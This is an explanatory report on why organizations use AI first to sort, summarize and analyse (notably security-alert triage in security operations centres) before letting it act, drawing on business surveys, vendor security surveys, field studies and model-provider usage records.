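# Why AI adoption lands first in triage and analysis rather than core operations

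## Triage, analysis and action: the terms and the claim

Organizations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) tend to use it first to sort, summarize and report, and to avoid letting it act without a person's approval. Triage means ranking incoming cases by urgency or relevance to determine which ones a person looks at and in what order. Analysis means producing information, such as a summary, a draft or a diagnosis of a fault, for a person who then decides. Core operations are the activities that produce what an organization exists to deliver, such as treating patients, making goods or running live systems. The extent to which AI reaches triage and analysis before core operations affects how soon it changes the wider economy and which uses need oversight first.

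A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers for intrusions. It reviews alerts, which are automatic notices that something on the network matched a suspicious pattern. Nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. Suppose four analysts start the day with 600 alerts. At ten minutes each, one analyst can review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the team can review 192 and must leave 408. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, gives the example of a mid-sized organization with 4,500 alerts a day, which would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each.

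The team therefore gives the alerts to a language model. For each one, the model pulls the related log entries, looks up the machine and its user, merges duplicates and writes a few lines on what probably happened. By mid-morning it has worked through 600 alerts and produced a ranked list, and the analysts start on the top forty. One alert concerns a laptop in the accounts department that began contacting an unfamiliar server minutes after its user opened an email attachment. The model's summary describes the traffic as typical of malware and proposes disconnecting the laptop from the network. An analyst rings the user, learns that the laptop is halfway through the monthly payroll run, reads the log entries herself and disconnects it anyway, which is the only change made to the network that day.

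### Two claims that often travel together

The claim that AI takes on triage and analysis before core operations combines two separate claims.

A function is a line of work such as finance, legal affairs or production. The claim about functions is that organizations adopt AI in support functions before production, so a hospital would use it in billing before using it on the wards. The claim about steps is that within any function, including production, organizations use AI for analysis before they use it for action.

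The claim about functions and the claim about steps can each be true without the other. If a hospital's billing software files insurance claims without human review, while the wards have no AI, only the claim about functions holds. If a carmaker's first use of AI is a camera system that points out faulty welds on the assembly line, and a worker decides which parts to scrap, only the claim about steps holds.

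The claim about functions also depends on the organization. Sorting security alerts is support work for a bank, but it is a core operation for an outside firm that sells it as a service. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, notes that many organizations pay an outside firm to do the monitoring, sometimes as a first line of triage that passes serious cases back to internal staff. The claim about steps does not depend on the organization, since disconnecting a laptop is an action whoever does it.

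Both claims are also about order in time, but most of the evidence comes from a single point in time. A survey that finds summarizing more common than acting is equally consistent with acting coming later and with it never coming. Repeated surveys help a little. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that the most common use of AI among security practitioners moved from spotting anomalies in 2025 to investigating incidents in 2026, which is closer to making a decision. Studies of analysts at work are another kind of evidence. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on a triage system, cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) in which analysts used language models mainly to help them understand things and seldom to make the triage decision itself.

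Both claims are testable in security, medical imaging, clinics, litigation and software development, because organizations in each field use some AI that advises and some that acts.

### The four stages of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a widely used framework for deciding which parts of a job a machine should take over, and to what extent. They divided the work into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the security team, gathering means collecting the log entries around an alert, and analysing means working out that the laptop's traffic resembles malware. Choosing means deciding to disconnect the laptop rather than reset a password or watch for another day, and doing means sending the command that disconnects it.

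Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of levels rather than a single level of automation. The team described above automates gathering almost completely and analysis heavily. The model plays a small part in choosing, because it proposes a course of action, and no part in doing. Parasuraman and colleagues judged such profiles first by their effect on the people who remain in the job, since automation changes what those people do as well as replacing some of it. The reliability of the machine and the consequences of a wrong decision or action came second.

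The claim about steps is that organizations use AI to automate gathering and analysing before choosing and doing. Older machinery often automated the doing first. Stamping presses and welding robots did physical work, while people decided what to make, long before software could read a fault report. Starting with gathering and analysing is therefore peculiar to AI, or at least to AI that works mainly with information, and needs its own explanation.

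### The four permission levels

The stages describe the work a machine does. An organization also decides what the machine may do without human approval, and the usual arrangements fall into four levels of permission.

| Permission level | What the AI may do | The laptop in the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Collect and summarize information | The AI describes the suspicious traffic and proposes nothing |
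| Recommend | Propose a course of action as well | The AI proposes disconnection and an analyst carries it out |
| Act after human approval | Carry out an action once a person accepts it | The AI prepares the command and sends it when an analyst approves |
| Act alone | Carry out actions without approval of each one | The AI disconnects the laptop and records what it did |

Human approval means that an AI system proposes an action and a person must accept it before it happens. Autonomous action means that the system changes something in the world without a person approving that particular step. The action is still autonomous if the organization approved the system in general or set limits on it beforehand.

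Other schemes divide the levels slightly differently. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has levels for observing only, analysing and recommending, acting after approval, acting alone within set bounds and, at the top, passing some authority to other agents. It puts summaries and recommendations on the same level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role. At its "approver" level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a sign-off, so it takes many steps autonomously. The paper lists as an open problem how to keep users at this level from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. If a user accepts every proposal unread, the system is in practice acting alone, whatever its assigned level.

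Some products offer these levels as settings. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes those for Defender for Endpoint, software that protects an organization's computers. Customers can turn automated investigation off, require approval for some or all clean-up actions, or let the software clean up by itself. The middle settings depend on a suspect file's location. Under one of them, the software removes files from ordinary folders on its own but needs approval to act in operating system folders. A request that gets no response within seven days expires and counts as refused. A single product can therefore have two permission levels at once, depending on what a mistake would damage.

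Microsoft's settings are also evidence against the claim about steps. Full automation has been the default for new customers since August 2020, well before security teams had language models to summarize their alerts, and Microsoft recommends it to everyone. The company reports that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. This is the vendor's own comparison, and customers chose their settings, so part of the difference may come from the kind of customer that chooses each one. Still, autonomous action is long established and routine in this area of security, where the task is narrow and an administrator can undo a mistaken clean-up.

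A setting that requires approval also does not guarantee that a person approves every action. According to Microsoft, customers who choose the middle level for a group of devices still allow "attack disruption", a feature that can contain a device during an attack with no manual approval. In the working day above, the software could have cut off the accounts laptop by itself, but the team had chosen to keep that step for a person, which led to the phone call about the payroll run. Many teams make the same choice. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by the vendor Darktrace, 70% of security professionals said their AI acts with human approval and 14% said it acts independently.

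Official advice also favours limiting the higher levels to low-stakes tasks. In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and take actions toward a goal. They told organizations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also wanted a person to approve high-impact actions, and CyberScoop reported that they wanted the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

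### Recall, precision and the cases nobody opens

Take a day with 1,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks. A triage tool flags 100 alerts for people to examine, and 9 of those are real. Two measures describe how well it did:

- Recall is the share of the cases that matter which the tool finds: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of the cases it flags that do matter: 9 of 100, or 9%.

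The tenth attack is a false negative, a case that matters but that the tool misses. It is among the 900 set-aside cases, which no one examines because the tool ranked them so low.

Even with a precision of 9%, the tool is a large improvement on having none, although analysts will find nothing in 91 of the 100 alerts it flags. At ten minutes each, the flagged alerts take under 17 hours to review, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. About one in eleven of the alerts analysts open is a real attack, up from one in a hundred without the tool.

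Precision is also easy to measure, because the analysts open every flagged alert and can count the real ones. To measure recall, someone has to look through the set-aside cases. A team that opened 90 of the 900 at random would spend 15 hours and have a one-in-ten chance of finding the missed attack. The time required probably helps explain why, in Bromiley's survey, 37% of practitioners tracked precision and only 25% tracked recall.

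Sorting also determines what people will not see. In the working day described above, the model was only allowed to make recommendations, but analysts never looked at alerts it ranked too low for them to reach, so its ranking determined what happened to those alerts.

Some teams guard against this by having a person review every verdict before an alert closes. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, puts the share of AI users who do so at 57%, though the review uses up much of the time that triage saves. AI triage should also be compared with what people did before, which was often to leave alerts unopened. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a vendor's finding that 55% of alerts are never investigated. A crowded queue could also hide an attack before AI triage. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the breach at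 the American retailer Target, where a security product had raised alerts that were lost among the others.

How many attacks an AI triage agent misses depends heavily on its design. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed the records of a four-day simulated attack through a working alert system and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. They gave each alert to language-model agents that could search the surrounding logs and had to either close the alert or pass it to an analyst. The five common agent designs they tested missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

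The researchers traced many of these misses to empty searches. When an agent looked for related activity and found no records, it tended to close the alert, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. In that situation, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made matters worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors.

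Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent must commit to a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third acts as judge and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The system missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%), but it passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

These results come from a single simulated attack, and 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which an intruder probes a website for hidden pages or weak spots. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, a far larger share than any real team sees, which inflates precision. By the published rates, the improved system passed about 230 alerts to analysts, about 12 of them harmless, for a precision near 95%. With the same error rates on the stream of 1,000 alerts and 10 attacks, it would still find nearly every attack but would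 also flag about 12 harmless alerts, so its precision would fall to about 45%.

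## What firms say they use AI for

The broadest evidence on where AI enters organizations comes from government surveys of businesses. The largest is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers across every industry except farming. The Bureau contacts a sixth of them every two weeks, so each firm gets the form once every twelve weeks for a year. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the survey included a supplement on AI, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). About 117,000 businesses responded, a rate of around 10%, so how well the results represent all employers depends on whether the firms that responded resemble those that didn't.

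In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate is 50% to 60%.

### Functions and tasks

Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing are the least common uses. Most adopters (57%) use AI in three functions or fewer.

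This ranking supports the claim that organizations adopt AI in support functions before production, but the questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) probably exaggerates the gap. It lists 15 functions and splits core operations across two, "production of goods" and the provision of services, products or merchandise. The percentages cover all AI-using firms, many of which are consultancies, banks and software companies that make no goods and could only answer "no" to the first. The labels also fit some firms badly, since marketing, for example, is what an advertising agency sells.

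There is no earlier ranking to compare this one with. The Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) explains that the first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, had a single question on applications and technologies, while the second has separate questions on techniques and functions. The data therefore cannot show which function a firm started with.

The form also asked how individual employees use AI. Among firms whose employees use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Only 13% reported coding, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), an economist's summary of the supplement. Nearly all of the leading tasks are analysis, but the question made that result more likely. It asked which tasks employees used generative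 AI "to assist with", and the options included nothing like making payments or changing a live system.

### Augmenting, replacing and cutting jobs

Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of AI users rely on it solely to augment tasks, meaning to help employees with work they already do. The underlying question let firms select any of three effects: supplementing an employee's task, performing a task an employee used to do, or introducing a new one. Tabarrok gives the shares as 44%, 10% and 11%, respectively. But 51.5% of AI-using firms chose "none of the above", according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so the 66% is not a share of all firms that use AI.

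That leaves 48.5% that reported any effect. Dividing 44 by 48.5 gives 91%, the share that Bonney and colleagues publish for firms using AI to augment tasks, alone or alongside other effects. The 66% must have the same base, so about 32% of AI-using firms said that AI only helped staff with existing work. About half noticed none of the three effects.

Even fewer firms have given AI a task that an employee used to do. They make up 10% of AI users and a little under 2% of all firms, and 71% of them said AI had taken over only a small number of tasks. More AI users (16.1%) had it do work that existing software or equipment used to do.

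Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 2.3% said it had increased it. Depth of use may matter, since in regressions by Bonney and colleagues, firms that had put AI into more functions or invested more in changing their operations for it were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and use by individual employees. These are correlations, and firms already planning to shrink might also be quicker to adopt AI.

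These results don't show whether organizations use AI for analysis before they use it for action, because the Bureau didn't ask whether the AI acts or whether a person approves what it does. The closest question, on replacing employees' tasks, doesn't measure either. A firm whose AI writes the weekly sales summary that an assistant used to write would tick "perform a task previously done by an employee", although the AI only informs a manager. A shop whose chatbot issues refunds on its own, while staff handle the difficult complaints, might tick "supplement or enhance", although the chatbot acts without approval.

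### The change of question in November 2025

The survey's main AI question also changed on the day the supplement began. Until then, each firm reported whether it used AI "in producing goods or services"; afterward, it reported whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The measured rate of AI use rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization.

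The jump is informative because the two questions differ mainly in whether they count AI used outside production. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, measures the jump in five large industries. The relative increase was smallest in professional, scientific and technical services (10.6 percentage points, or 47%) and largest in manufacturing (7.5 points, or 159%). The manufacturing figures imply a rate of about 4.7% under the old question.

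| | Old question | New question | Share of new-question users who would also have said yes to the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about 4.7% | about 12.2% | 39% |
| Professional services | about 22.6% | about 33.2% | 68% |
| All firms | 10% | 17.3% | 58% |

The last column is calculated as if the wording caused the whole jump. On that assumption, about six in ten manufacturers that use AI do not use it in producing what they sell, compared with about a third of professional firms. Manufacturers clearly separate factory work from office work, and most of their AI seems to be in the office. Law and accounting firms have almost no such separation, since a drafted letter may be both paperwork and the product.

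Other factors could explain part of the jump. AI use was already growing, but the old series had gained only 3.9 points in the year to September, so two or three months of growth at that pace would add less than one point. Sampling error matters more for individual industries. Goldschlag puts the standard errors for sectors at one to three points, which is large relative to a starting rate of 4.7%, so the 159% figure is much less certain than the direction of change. The supplement also lengthened the form from the usual nine minutes to about 20, and may have changed who completed it.

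The new wording may also have captured lighter use. A plant manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up a shift report could reasonably have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one, even though this use is close to production, because it is trivial. The jump may therefore include both AI in other departments and AI that firms had thought too minor to mention, and only the first supports the claim about functions.

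Later releases track how many firms use AI but not what they use it for. The share of firms using AI reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Census figures compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Since 19 October the form has said "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, following an executive order, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. The new name barely changed the answers, although widening the question's scope had earlier changed them by seven points. The Bureau plans to repeat the AI supplement, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), which would allow the first comparison of functions over time.

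Workers describe a similar mix of tasks. In a separate Census survey, covered in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), about 55% of workers said they use AI on the job. The most common uses were searching for information or technical help (37%), drafting text (32%), generating ideas (32%) and interpreting, translating or summarizing information (31%).

### Purposes of use in Europe

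European statistics are weaker evidence that AI reaches production late. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, which 11.8% of all businesses did, or well over half of those using AI. That agrees with the American evidence on tasks.

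Among EU manufacturers using AI in 2024, 27.1% used it for marketing and sales and 26.2% for production processes, according to Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, which draws on Eurostat data. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports 28.9% for marketing or sales and 26.9% for production or services across all industries. These also appear to be shares of firms that already use AI. The marketing and sales share is higher in both cases, but by two percentage points or less.

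Part of the difference comes from how the surveys define their categories. The Spanish figure combines production with services, while the American form separates them, which makes core operations look smaller in the American data. European figures also exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, which dominate an American count that weights every firm equally. AI may also reach production sooner in larger firms with a production line. The European data therefore suggest that AI tends to reach triage and analysis before core operations, but that in manufacturing, offices may be only slightly ahead of factories.

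INE also measured the use of AI that lets machines make their own decisions about how to move, based on observing their surroundings. The American form omits this category. The figure was 23.8% for Spanish firms with 250 or more employees, though this may again be a share of only those that use AI. The category covers warehouse robots and similar equipment, which a firm can limit to a fixed space and a narrow job. The figure doesn't show how closely people supervise the machines, but a survey with no question about AI that takes action will miss such uses.

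### Usage records from a model provider

AI companies' records of what customers ask their models to do provide a different kind of evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes analyses of its records as the Anthropic Economic Index. Some customers type into a chat window, while others have their own software send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through the API followed "automation" patterns, in which the user hands over a task and gets back a result with little collaboration, compared with about 50% of uses in the chat product.

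The 77% figure is much higher than the survey's one in ten AI-using firms that have replaced an employee's task, mainly because the survey counts firms and the records count uses. Suppose 18 firms use AI. At each of 17 firms, staff ask a chatbot 100 questions a day and work through the answers. The remaining firm has connected a model to its order system, which sends 10,000 requests a day. Automated requests are then about 85% of the total, although only one firm in 18 has automated anything.

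The customers differ too. A business needs programmers to use an API, and coding was one of the largest uses of both channels. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai by February 2026 and was moving towards the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for a growing share. Anthropic's records therefore over-represent early adopters and software work, and they cover only one provider. A national survey has the opposite bias because it counts each business equally, whether it is a corner shop or a software company.

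"Automation" also has a broader meaning in these records than in the four permission levels. The security team's 600 alert summaries would probably count as automation because no one collaborates with the model on them, even though an analyst still makes the decision. Such a measure doesn't distinguish between automating a step of analysis and letting the AI act on the result, so the share of automation could rise because of much more machine analysis, with no increase in autonomous action.

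Anthropic's 2026 work comes closer to measuring autonomy but still has part of this limit. Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts from November 2025, including how much autonomy the user gave the model. A transcript can show that a user let the model choose its own steps, but it may not show whether someone checked the result before it took effect. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) separates API use from conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. In the report, Anthropic also writes that it had lacked visibility into effects outside users' sessions, and it presents the first results of a survey started in April 2026 to fill that gap.

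Workers report more delegation to AI than firms do. In *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults by the research group Epoch AI, 20% said AI now handles at least one task that they used to pass to a coworker or contractor. Under 2% of all firms in the Census supplement said AI had taken over an employee's task. Some of the difference arises because large firms employ many of the workers but make up a small share of firms. The person who fills in the Census form may also not know that a colleague has stopped sending translations to a freelancer. Even so, of the ten tasks Epoch AI studied, maintaining records had the lowest AI use, at 25% of the people who do it. An unchecked error in that task stays in files that others rely on.

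## Security teams: sorting alerts before stopping attacks

Business surveys rarely record whether an AI system acts or only advises, but surveys of security teams do. Several groups of researchers have also worked beside security analysts or read the questions that analysts typed into a language model. Security therefore offers a more direct test of the claim that AI is adopted first in triage and analysis.

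### One alert from detection to containment

A sales manager's account signs in from Lyon at 9:02 and from Singapore at 9:20. The cause could be an intruder who has the password or something harmless, such as a phone that connects through a company server in Asia. Security staff call this an "impossible travel" alert. It can pass through five steps: detection, triage, investigation, verdict and containment.

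A fixed rule can detect suspicious sign-ins by comparing the distance between two sign-ins with the time between them. Language models play little part in this detection. Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) objected that alarms should not depend on chance and that feeding a model millions of log entries a day would take too much computing power.

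A detection rule that is too strict misses intruders, and one that is too loose fills the queue with false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security team in which about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts sends analysts about 100 false alarms for every alert from a real attack. Some teams cope by switching rules off. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% had done so or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate the alerts.

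Triage determines how soon anyone looks at the two sign-ins. The median organization in that survey receives about 100 alerts a day, and an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up. An AI tool can read and rank each alert at once, but analysts may never open one that it ranks too low. In the survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later put customer data at risk, took systems down or disrupted the business.

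Investigating an alert means collecting evidence about it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students did this while working as analysts in a university's security team, during a study of about 14 months. For a typical alert, they checked four kinds of system: outside services that rate internet addresses, the team's own logs, a tool that shows which device held an address at a given time, and a register that links devices to people. They spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of the time making the final judgment.

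The researchers built an AI agent that does these lookups and drafts the report. All its tools are read-only, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on live alerts. They reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases, and it saved the heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of the time per ticket.

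That estimate compares logged times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. Reuse also shows only that analysts accepted the output, which could still be wrong. The researchers concluded that ease of checking increased adoption more than accuracy alone did. During the trial they added screenshots of each lookup so that analysts could see the evidence much as they would in a manual investigation.

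The verdict on the sales manager's account may depend on facts that no log contains, such as whether the company has just moved its staff phones to a new network. A model without those facts can mistake a harmless event for an attack, which wastes an analyst's time, or miss a real attack, which leaves the intruder inside. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft.

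Prophet Security asked AI users how often the AI's verdict matched what an experienced analyst would conclude. 30% said at least 90% of the time, 44% said between 70% and 89%, and 22% said between 50% and 69%. At 80% agreement, a team with 100 alerts a day would see the AI and the analyst disagree on 20 of them, though the analyst would not always be right.

Containment means disabling an account or cutting a machine off from the network. The harm from a mistake depends on the target. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account is a minor problem, since an administrator can unlock it the next day, and that delaying containment is the greater risk. A manager said that isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner's domain interrupts the business. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already used a language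 model to automate parts of its response, including the triage of impossible-travel alerts.

### What analysts ask language models to do

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the largest record of analysts' everyday use of language models. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks, sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts volunteered and could ask whatever they liked through a browser window. Three researchers classified each query by the task behind it, after checking on a shared sample that their classifications agreed.

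The most common task was understanding or writing commands, at 31% of queries, often in the form "what does this do?" Editing or generating text made up 22%, and code and search patterns 11%. Of the conversations with more than one query, 75% had only two or three. According to the *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) by CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data, only 4% of requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious.

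The set-up made part of this result inevitable. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data. It could not have isolated a machine, and it would often have lacked the evidence to reach a verdict. But analysts could still have asked it whether a command was malicious, and they mostly asked what the command did.

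Use was also uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 queries and 34 of the 45 sending few, but the ten most common tasks stayed in the same order when the researchers left out the ten heaviest users. Daily use grew from fewer than 10 queries in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and an agent connected to the team's own logs, like the one at the university, can take over far more of an investigation.

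Thurner and colleagues covered more organizations and a later period, interviewing 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test their own employer's systems by attacking them. On a shared online whiteboard, each participant listed possible uses for language models, placed them on a grid of impact against feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow. They then argued against their own design. The researchers recorded whether each statement came from actual use or from expectation.

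Participants rated writing incident reports highly on both impact and feasibility. One engineer was still testing automated report-writing when interviewed and later told the researchers that it had gone into production. Almost all participants found the models helpful for summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

Participants feared missed attacks most. Older detection tools had worn analysts out with false alarms, but participants rated over-reliance on a model, which may let a real attack through, as the most serious risk they discussed. Most wanted the models to err towards raising alarms and leave the final check to a person.

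About half of them blamed unreliable output on missing context, including their own team's inability to give the model the right data. If they are right, better models alone will not bring AI closer to stopping attacks, and teams will first have to connect tools that don't share data. The researchers warn that their participants know security better than they know language models and may have misjudged the cause. The researchers also recruited only people who had used the models, most of them in Western Europe.

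Online discussions show a similar pattern. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters discussed incident response and triage most, but when they described tools they had adopted, they wrote more about low-risk tasks they set themselves. They mostly used models to support their own decisions, less often used them inside triage systems with human review, and rarely gave them full control over stopping an attack. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's job, and Reddit users probably take up new tools sooner than most.

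Analysts' caution can change, however. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two doctoral students who spent six months inside a multinational company's security team. They built AI tools with the team's analysts and revised them after each round of comments. The analysts were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. The tools traced the causes of incidents, identified machines and wrote database searches, which are all analysis tasks.

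### What teams permit AI to do

Three surveys put numbers on permission, and at first sight they contradict each other.

| Survey | Who answered | AI takes some actions alone | AI acts after approval | AI recommends, a person acts | AI only reads and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | 1,540 security staff in 14 countries, mostly in leadership roles | 14% | 70% | 13% | 2% (no role in decisions) |
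| Prophet Security | AI users among 250 security staff | 43% | not reported | 44% | 13% |
| Bromiley (SANS) | AI users among 536 practitioners | 7% ("fully autonomous") | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Differences in the categories probably explain much of the widest gap, between 14% and 43%. Suppose a team's AI quarantines suspicious emails automatically but asks before it isolates a server. Prophet Security would count the team among the 30% that let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically. Another 13% extend this to medium-risk actions. The same team fits both the "high" and "medium" levels of autonomy in Darktrace's categories, and a careful respondent might well choose "medium".

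The surveys also cover different groups, since Darktrace put its question to all its respondents, while Prophet Security's figures appear to describe only the 40% of its respondents who run AI, or about 100 people. Darktrace collected its answers in October and November 2025, and Prophet Security published in August 2026, so some of the gap may reflect real growth.

The answers also varied by rank. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Only 5% of the chiefs said it could do no more than recommend, compared with 27% of the analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate what their teams have deployed. Since leaders make up most of the sample, the 14% may be too high.

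In the SANS survey, 39% of respondents used AI for "automated incident response" and 7% called their deployment "fully autonomous". Both figures can be true because they come from different questions. For the first, respondents could choose several uses from a list, and "automated" can cover opening a ticket or collecting evidence as well as disabling an account. The second question was about maturity, and its other options included "early production" and "experimental", so a team testing a tool that acts alone could have answered "experimental".

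No respondent in Prophet Security's survey gives AI full unsupervised autonomy. If 7% of teams did, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be below one in a thousand, so the difference from SANS's 7% must come from the wording or the choice of respondents. SANS described its category as operating "with very little oversight", which allows some supervision.

Prophet Security found that 57% of AI users have a person review every verdict before an alert is closed. The figure doesn't cover containment, so a tool could lock an account within seconds and still wait for an analyst before closing the alert. Respondents also reported other approaches, with 40% having senior analysts examine a sample, 19% relying on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% having no formal process.

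Each survey has a commercial interest behind it. Darktrace sells security software that can isolate attacks on its own. Prophet Security sells an AI analyst, and its summary emphasizes uninvestigated alerts and abandoned in-house tools, which are both reasons to buy one. SANS sells security training, and its survey report recommends investing in skills. Bromiley, who wrote the SANS report, works at Prophet Security, and Backslash, a security company, sponsored the report.

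These interests would tend to inflate reports of AI use, and a company that sells autonomous response has little reason to understate how many customers allow it. But it might want to show demand for a feature it can supply, such as explainable AI. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence. The finding that most teams still require human approval for most AI actions is more credible, because both vendors that asked about approval reported it.

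### From spotting anomalies to investigating incidents

The SANS series is the best source on change over time. Anomaly detection was the top use in 2025, at 53%, but fell to 39% in 2026, level with automated response. Incident investigation rose from third place to first over the same period, at 47%.

Teams did not necessarily stop using AI to detect anomalies. The share of practitioners whose organizations actively use AI in security rose from 50% to 78% over the same year. If the percentages for each use are shares of AI users, about 27% of all respondents used AI to spot anomalies in 2025 and about 30% in 2026. Anomaly detection would then have lost its lead mainly because newer users chose other tasks, above all investigation. Because the two surveys covered different people, we can't tell from them whether any one team moved from spotting anomalies to later steps such as investigation.

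Practitioners' trust in AI also does not rise or fall steadily along the chain from triage to response. Bromiley reports that 49% were confident in AI to classify threats without human involvement, and 37% were confident in it for triage and for incident response. Only 30% were confident in it for the step in between, confirming that a threat is real. One possible reason is that the response to a confirmed attack often follows a written procedure, while confirming a threat depends on knowing what is normal in that organization.

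Complaints have increased as use has widened. In 2026, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% the year before. About two-thirds said an AI tool had misled their team at least once in the past 12 months, and 22% said this had happened more than ten times. These figures do not show that the tools got worse, because wider use gives people more chances to see failures. But only a quarter of practitioners track recall, so most teams cannot tell how many attacks their tools miss.

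Many security teams also use AI without building it into a defined workflow. Crowley's survey found that 79% of security teams use AI or machine-learning tools, while 36% have made them part of such a workflow.

### Filters that act without asking

Spam filters, antivirus programs and intrusion-prevention systems have acted without human approval for decades. A spam filter diverts a message before its recipient sees it, antivirus software quarantines a suspect file, and an intrusion-prevention system drops network traffic that matches a known attack. Like the automatic clean-up in Microsoft's Defender, they are counterexamples to the claim about steps.

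The work suited automatic action. Each tool makes one narrow check on one object, such as whether a file matches known malware. The tools had to act without human approval because nobody could review every email sent to a large company, and a malicious file can do its damage within seconds of being opened. Most mistakes did little harm and were easy to undo, since a user can retrieve a message from the junk folder.

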